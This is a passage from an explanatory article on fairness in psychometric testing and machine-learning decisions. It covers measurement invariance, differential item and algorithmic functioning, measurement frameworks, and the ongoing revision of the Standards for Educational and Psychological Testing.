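This example contradicts part of the 2008 paper, whose formula for groups with unequal spreads gave the higher true negative rate to the group with the narrower spread. Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, found that this inequality was backwards and that the result also depends on how many standard deviations each group's average lies above the required ability. The 2008 paper had obscured this dependence by setting the required ability to zero. When the spreads differ, the group with the wider spread has the higher true positive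 rate and positive predictive value if its average lies more standard deviations above the requirement than the other group's. If its average lies fewer standard deviations above, it has the higher true negative rate and negative predictive value.

The corrected result needs fewer assumptions than the original. The two groups' abilities only need to have the same general shape, from a family that includes the bell curve and the uniform distribution, and the chance of passing must depend only on ability and rise with it. Abilities that thin out exponentially at the top are an exception. A group with a higher average then has the same true positive rate as the other, because the suitable members of both groups are spread above the requirement in the same way.

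Heesen and Romeijn compare this with the results of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan and of Chouldechova, which they regard as a rediscovery. Those results show that error rates and predictive values can't both be equal across groups when base rates differ, but an institution can still equalize one or the other. Measurement invariance is a stronger assumption, and under it an institution may be unable to equalize either. In the table, for example, the base rates are equal and every kind of accuracy still differs.

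Conversely, a test with equal error rates can fail measurement invariance. The hiring test in the original trial had equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates for two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. If success at work means having enough ability, and ability follows a bell curve in each group, that test cannot be measurement invariant. At some ability level, it must give equally able members of the two groups different chances of passing. An auditor who approved the test because its error rates matched would have approved unequal treatment of equally able people, which DIF analysis is designed to detect.

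### Psychometric tools in machine learning

Youmi Suk and K. T. Han adapted DIF to algorithms in 2024 as differential algorithmic functioning. Their method needs a decision, a protected attribute, and a "fair" variable that decisions may legitimately depend on. It uses the Mantel-Haenszel ratio and other DIF methods to test whether people with the same value of the fair variable get different decisions depending on their protected attribute. They demonstrated it on algorithms that decide which American pupils should repeat a grade. Suk's research group, Youmi Lab, also lists a version for combinations of attributes.

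The managers in the trial who overrode the test's recommendations hired 450 of the 500 applicants it recommended from group a, 304 of the 380 it recommended from group b, and nobody else. If the recommendation is the fair variable, the odds of a recommended applicant being hired are 9 in group a and 4 in group b, a ratio of 2.25. The method therefore detects that the managers were stricter with group b.

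However, the result depends on the choice of the fair variable. The method gives a ratio of 1.63 for the test's own recommendations if it doesn't match people on anything, and exactly 1 if it matches them on Y. In the second case, the method is checking for separation. People agree that answers to a test question should depend on the ability being tested, but they disagree about what a hiring decision should depend on, which was the original dispute.

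Hutchinson and Mitchell suggested a different analog, which compares the features of people who have the same score. For example, a lender could check whether income differs between groups among borrowers with the same predicted chance of repaying. This comparison is easy to compute but hard to interpret. The questions on an arithmetic test all measure roughly the same ability, so a question stands out if groups with the same total score do differently on it. Income and credit history measure different things, and in a model's score, a high value on one can make up for a low value on the other. Two borrowers can have the same score because one earns more and the other has a longer record of repayment, even if neither feature is flawed.

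Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach focus on the target instead of the decision. Their *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) argues that systems often involve properties nobody can observe, such as teacher effectiveness or the risk of reoffending, and that many harms come from a mismatch between the property and how a developer measured it. They ask developers to test for reliability and construct validity, as a test publisher would. They also treat fairness itself as a contested construct, so two fairness measures may disagree because they are based on different ideas of fairness. Developers can't use the framework to decide which idea to adopt.

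Programs that infer personality or skill from text or video are closest to tests. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* (Tay, Woo and colleagues, 2022) defines such a model as biased if it gives different scores to groups with the same level of the trait, or if its predictions are more accurate for one group than for another. A model can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. In the example with unequal spreads, the test measures both groups in the same way, but it could count as biased under the second condition because the correlation between ability and score is 0.71 in group a and 0.89 in group b.

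*Rethinking Item Fairness Using Single World Intervention Graphs* (2026), by Suk and Weicong Lyu, uses causal diagrams to redefine DIF as the difference in how a question would work if people were assigned to one group or to the other. This definition is open to the objection that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raised about sex. Ordinary DIF avoids that objection because it compares real people. Other researchers are using machine learning to do the psychometric work. In 2025 Maeda and Lu tried to predict DIF with language models. Such predictions might let a publisher catch a bad question before any applicant sees it.

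*Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML* recommends checking the measurement with psychometric tools first, then checking the decisions with machine-learning tools. That order makes sense because adjusting a decision can't fix a target that measures the wrong thing. The checks will still sometimes conflict, because a test that passes the measurement checks will often have unequal error rates across groups.

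### The Testing Standards

The testing profession has published its answers to some of these questions in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) have issued jointly since 1966. Early editions hardly mentioned fairness. The 1999 edition included Cleary's definition of bias. According to NCME's *Testing Standards*, the current edition, from 2014, has a separate chapter on fairness that replaced several narrower ones.

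The 2014 edition describes fairness as "responsiveness to individual characteristics and testing contexts", and aims for scores that support valid interpretations for their intended uses. A fair test must reflect the same construct for everyone who takes it, and must not help or harm people because of characteristics irrelevant to that construct. The first requirement is close to measurement invariance, and the second applies to the SAT's old penalty for guessing. Neither requirement is a rate that an auditor could calculate from a table of A, D and Y. The 2014 edition also noted a tension between companies keeping their algorithms proprietary and test users needing to evaluate them, for example in automated essay scoring.

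The three organizations are now revising the *Standards*. Respondents to a survey analyzed in Zahner, Steedle and colleagues' *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* asked for guidance on artificial intelligence and machine learning, and for attention to fairness throughout the book. The organizations named the drafting committee in June 2024, in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*. The committee presented its work to members at three joint sessions in 2026. According to AERA, one covered major changes to the chapters on developing, administering and scoring tests, the steps that the *Psychometrika* article found missing from the machine-learning comparison.

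That article gave 2025 as the expected year for the new edition. In June 2026, NCME's *President's Message* (2026) reported that the revision was on track for public comment in early fall. The 2014 edition, which the governing bodies of all three organizations approved, remains the reference until they adopt a successor.
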